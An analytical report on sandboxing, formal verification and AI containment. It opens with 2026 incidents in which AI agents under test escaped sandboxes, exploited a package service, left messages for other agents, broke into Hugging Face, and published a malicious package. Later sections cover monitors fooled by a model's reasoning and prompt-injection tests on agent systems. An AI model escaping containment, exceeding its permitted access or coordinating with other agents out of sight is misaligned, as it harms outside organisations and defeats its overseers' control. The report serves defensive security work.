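In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. During training in May, agents began leaving files in the service for other agents to read. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on a hacking exercise looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

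Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12 and the alert that led to the full investigation to July 19. That is 68 days, compared with the 42 days the HACMS red team had for each assessment. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had asked them to attack OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

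Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its model Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. It later found a fourth incident in another run. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company, were connected by mistake. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

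Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions on the internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Which incidents a proof could have excluded

An engineer can draw a test environment as a graph, with an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can send data to the second. Let Reach(s) be everything that a sandbox s can reach by following the arrows. The strictest containment rule is

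internet ∉ Reach(s).

A simple program can check this for every path in the graph, much as CASE's tools compared the information flows in a model with those in the finished build.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the graph contained an arrow to the internet that nobody had intended. The check would have found it if it had used the real configuration, including the outside company's part, but would have passed a graph based on what Anthropic believed about the environment. A verified kernel alone would not have helped, because seL4 enforces the configuration it is given even when that configuration is mistaken.

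OpenAI's environment would also have failed the check, because the path from the sandbox through the package service to the internet existed by design. Containment depended on the service forwarding only legitimate requests for packages. Every command to the HACMS quadcopter similarly had to pass through a single component that checked credentials. But the quadcopter's designers had kept that component fairly small, while OpenAI relied on a general-purpose commercial product. To rule out the escape, engineers would have had to verify how the service forwards requests, replace it with something simpler, or copy the packages in beforehand and disconnect the service.

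The message board is harder to exclude. If a policy lets two agents write to and read from the same service, seL4's confidentiality theorem does not rule out information flowing between them through that service. A proof that the agents are separated would have to cover the service and show that nothing one agent stores there affects what another can read.

| Incident | Cause | What a proof would have had to cover |
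|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Unintended internet connection | The actual network configuration |
| OpenAI's escape to the internet | Flaws in a permitted service | The service's handling of requests |
| OpenAI's message board | A service that agents shared | Separation of agents inside the service |
| UK AI Security Institute | Harmful use of permitted access | A rule about which actions are acceptable |

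No containment proof would have prevented the last incident, because the testers had allowed the connection. The incident resembles a drone receiving a valid but harmful command.

OpenAI says it has since built network controls meant to stop any single compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet or to other internal networks. In the graph, every route out would then have to cross at least two barriers. Requiring two barriers is useful even without proofs, but only if they fail independently. Two copies of the same package service would not, because they would share the same flaws.

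Better training and monitoring reduce how often a barrier is needed to stop a model, but they do not replace the barrier. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the original incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A check of the network does not depend on the model's explanation. OpenAI tested its monitors on its own incident and says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but they were not running on the tests that led to the break-in.

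### How much software a sandbox trusts

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Linux 7.4 has nearly 42 million lines, according to Linux Magazine's *NVIDIA Released Driver for Upcoming NVIDIA 560 GPU for Linux*, or about 4,200 times as many. A flaw in a sandbox's Linux kernel can let an agent out even if the network configuration is right. Axios reports that on July 19, OpenAI's agents identified a recently disclosed flaw affecting a Linux machine underneath their test environment.

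AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of their arithmetic, and each GPU needs a driver. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code In Linux* reports that AMD's driver makes up 15 percent of the Linux kernel. About 5.1 million of the driver's lines are code rather than comments or blanks. Verifying that code would take about 15,000 person-years at seL4's pace, which ARIA estimates at one person-year per 340 lines.

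AI has made that calculation less discouraging, since Claude has written 180 million lines of proof about ordinary libraries. The specification is harder, because a proof about a driver needs a precise description of the chip, and manufacturers keep much of that information secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to work out what NVIDIA's security processors do by intercepting their communication with other software. They found that a company talk and NVIDIA's patents assign the same tasks to different processors. Only the manufacturer could supply a reliable model of such a chip.

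Engineers can instead isolate the driver, as Boeing did with the helicopter's camera software. Cohesix, an open-source system for controlling GPU computers, runs on seL4 but leaves the GPU and its software on an ordinary host. Cohesix's *GPU Nodes* explains that the worker on seL4 handles only permissions to use the GPU and never touches the device. This keeps the trusted part small, but it protects only decisions about who may use the GPU, not the model or data on it. The host also needs containment, because a hostile program there could ignore the permissions.

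Putting the GPU on the seL4 machine would raise a different problem, because GPUs access memory directly and seL4's proofs do not cover the hardware that restricts that access.

### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now uses verified isolation in its commercial cloud. The cloud runs virtual machines from different customers on the same computer, and a hypervisor keeps them apart. AWS moved this task into a small component written in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor must go through this component and cannot access customers' data directly. Saidi announces in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that all cloud computers based on AWS's Graviton5 processor now use it.

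AWS's researchers proved in Isabelle that no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the verified operations. The models and proofs total about 330,000 lines and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that AWS is aiming the processor at AI agents. The isolation proofs are useful for programs that agents run on the main processor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, say the proofs don't yet cover the management of PCI devices. GPUs normally connect through PCI, so the isolation of a virtual machine with its own GPU still depends partly on unverified code.

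The proofs for the Nitro System, which Saidi calls the "first formally verified cloud hypervisor", cover only part of one component of the hypervisor. They concern access between virtual machines, not what a machine sends over a network it is allowed to use, so if OpenAI had run its sandboxes on this system, the agents could still have attacked the package service. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs, which would make its claims easier to assess than those about Boeing's helicopter.

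A less demanding approach is to check existing sandbox software for particular kinds of flaws. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses an automatic solver to find certain arithmetic errors in such software, and describes the method as less complete than the verification of seL4. Such a check could find a miscalculated buffer size but not an unintended connection to the internet.

### A team of agents on seL4

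*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested whether the kernel's capabilities can limit what agents do with their tools. The example is an accounts department with five agents. One reads suppliers' email, another compares invoices with the company's records, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. The email agent has a capability for the inbox but not for the bank, so if an email contains hidden instructions to pay a stranger, the kernel blocks any attempt by that agent to follow them.

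The kernel also labels each call with a number that identifies the caller, and the agent cannot change it. The bank can therefore tell from its records which agent approved a payment, whatever name that agent gives. Each agent has its own allowance of processor time, so an agent that floods a tool with requests cannot use up the others' time.

Alhindi tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. The share of successful attacks fell from 48 to 7 percent, and the agents still completed their tasks. In a harsher test where the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73 percent of attacks.

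The remaining 7 percent matters more than it may seem. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 emails would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it.

The kernel cannot check whether a permitted action is sensible, so the approval agent can still approve a false invoice. It also does not examine the text that agents pass to each other. A hidden instruction can travel from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator, because each transfer is permitted.

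It is therefore important to analyze the agents as a team. Meta's "Rule of Two" recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can access private data, and it can change something or send information out. In the accounts department, the email agent reads untrusted material, the invoice agent can see private records, and the payment agent can move money. Each agent may satisfy the rule even though the team has all three properties. Before the system runs, Alhindi's tools check for such combinations in the same description used to build it.

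That description is long even for a small office. The five agents and five tools became 22 compartments with 43 channels, and the full list of capabilities took up 60,207 lines. Designers must also fix the set of agents and tools in advance, so the method suits an accounts department better than a general assistant that may need a new tool at any time.

At every step, an agent sent its conversation to an outside language model through an unverified program on the host computer. That program could not use the bank directly, but an attacker who controlled it could read the conversation and change the model's answers. The whole system ran on an emulated processor, so the experiment did not show how it would perform on real hardware.

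### Protecting a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or other safeguards outside the model. In its call, ARIA asks for ways to keep weights secret and prevent tampering, but the programs since 2010 provide only part of that protection.

| Route to the weights | Memory-safe processor | Verified isolation |
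|---|---|---|
| Memory error in server software | Stops most such attacks | Limits the damage to one compartment |
| Hostile customer on the same computer | Helps if the attack needs a memory error | Stops it within the proof's coverage |
| Employee's valid credentials | No effect | Helps only if the policy denies that employee access |
| Flaw in the GPU's own software | No effect on the GPU | Cannot protect weights already on the GPU |
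| Imitation of the model from its answers | No effect | No effect |

HACMS excluded stolen credentials from its threat model (third row), but OpenAI's agents repeatedly found and used them, both in OpenAI's own systems and at Hugging Face. Engineers can reduce this risk by storing model weights so that no single employee or program can export them. They can then prove that the software enforces this rule.

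The GPU is the other weak point, because CHERI checks only the memory accesses of the processor that implements it, and a separate GPU reads the weights from its own memory. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode encrypts data moving between a protected virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU can also produce a signed report that it is genuine and in the right state, using a key burned into the chip during manufacture. These measures are meant to work even if the operator of the host computer is hostile.

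The weights must still be readable in GPU memory while the model runs. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's packaging to examine its internal connections. Such attacks are difficult and may destroy the chip, but a government might be willing to sacrifice many chips to get a leading model. The design also depends on the protected virtual machine, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies behind it. NVIDIA's system is mostly closed, so outsiders cannot verify it. Gu and colleagues reported several security findings to the company. Their test computer supported the protected mode on only one GPU at a time, while large models run on many.

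One defense suits formal proof particularly well because it needs no judgment about content. Suppose the weights take up S = 1 terabyte, and every connection out of the data center passes through a gateway that forwards at most r bytes per second. Copying the weights then takes at least

T = S/r.

If a gateway limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, sending a terabyte of model weights through it takes about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes more than three years. A proof that the gateway counts outgoing data correctly would hold however clever the thief is. But the proof covers only connections that pass through the gateway, so a thief could bypass it through an overlooked backup line, just as an overlooked internet connection undermined the isolation of Anthropic's test environment. A company that serves millions of customers may also need a much higher limit, and thieves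 can compress the weights or carry them out on a disk.

### Attacks on the network and proofs about it

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights may still be able to mislead the model. For example, they might print a pattern that makes a camera system report an object that isn't there. In 2019 DARPA announced a program on this problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). In 2021 GARD's researchers released a toolbox of attacks and defenses, a test bed called Armory, and more than 1,000 photographs of such patterns in public places. These products help people measure robustness but do not guarantee it.

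It is hard to measure how well a defense works because it may stop only the attacks its inventors tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 published defenses as examples and defeated each one with attacks designed for it. Similarly, attackers in the FETT bug bounty found more flaws when they could write their own programs.

A second DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, studied vehicles that rely on learned components. One case was an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centerline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely.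 Retraining the network on what they learned removed several kinds of failure, but the search did not prove that no others remained.

Proofs about neural networks do exist. Suppose a tiny network recognizes a sign from two brightness values, x₁ and x₂. It computes

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

and reports a sign if y > 0.6. A picture has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1. The quickest method bounds each part separately. The first part is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the second at least 0.3, so y is at least 0.5, which is not enough for a proof.

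But x₂ cannot be both 0.5 and 0.3. Throughout the permitted range, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are both positive, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at least 0.7. The network therefore recognizes the sign whatever the attacker does within those limits.

In larger networks, each max(0, …) may be either zero or positive, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 such units. Because 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits, their tool has to rule out most combinations without trying each one. The researchers proved, for instance, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

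Later tools can check simpler properties of much larger networks. By 2022 their annual competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The tools had to determine whether small changes to a particular picture could change the label the network gave it. Such a proof covers only that picture and slightly altered versions of it, and it does not establish that the label is right.

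The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle to verifying a language model than the model's size. Engineers can describe another aircraft by its distance and speed, but nobody can write an inequality that covers every request for help with a crime and no innocent ones. Requiring that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged doesn't work for text either, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. For now, engineers can more realistically prove properties of the software that checks and limits a model's actions, as in ARIA's gatekeeper.

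### Cheaper proofs and better attackers

AI helps both attackers and defenders. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. AI also makes proofs easier for defenders to produce.

Better attackers will concentrate on the assumptions behind those proofs. ARIA expects AI to make the layers below verified source code, such as compilers and processors, easier to attack. It wants to extend proofs to these layers, but processor manuals often describe instructions only in ordinary prose, with ambiguities that become apparent when two implementations behave differently.

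A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose a verified system depends on 20 unproved assumptions, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding and using such a gap, the overall risk is about 1.7 percent. If AI raises their chance to 80 percent, the risk rises to about 27 percent. If AI also lets the defenders prove 15 of the 20 assumptions, the chance of a gap falls to about 10 percent and the risk to about 8 percent. The additional proofs remove most of the added risk, but the system is still less secure than before AI improved.

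Defenders can also use the stronger search. Anthropic, for example, has reported flaws to the seL4 project, and OpenAI now continuously uses its models to attack its own network barriers. This favors defenders if they can find and repair flaws before others find them.

### The assumption that cryptography works

Some assumptions are beyond the reach of present proofs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* assumes strong cryptography on the quadcopter, and ARIA assumes it for its example servers. A proof about such a system has the form

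the mathematical problem is hard ⇒ the messages stay secret.

A cryptographic security proof may show that a system is secure if a certain problem is hard to solve. If someone finds an easy way to solve the problem, the proof remains correct but no longer shows that the system is secure. Mathematicians have not proved that the problems behind today's public-key cryptography are hard. Such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which remains an open question.

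If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, an attacker could break RSA, a widely used public-key method, and impersonate a verified web server that relied on it, even though every theorem about the server's code would still be true. The newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on different mathematical problems, so the discovery might not affect them. If the discoverers announced only that they had broken some common method, outsiders could not tell which verified systems depended on it and would have no reason to suspect the ciphers on the HACMS aircraft in particular.

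Engineers can prepare for such a discovery by making cryptography a separate component with its own contract. They can then replace a weakened algorithm without redoing the other proofs, but they would still have to update every deployed copy, and messages an attacker had already recorded would remain exposed.
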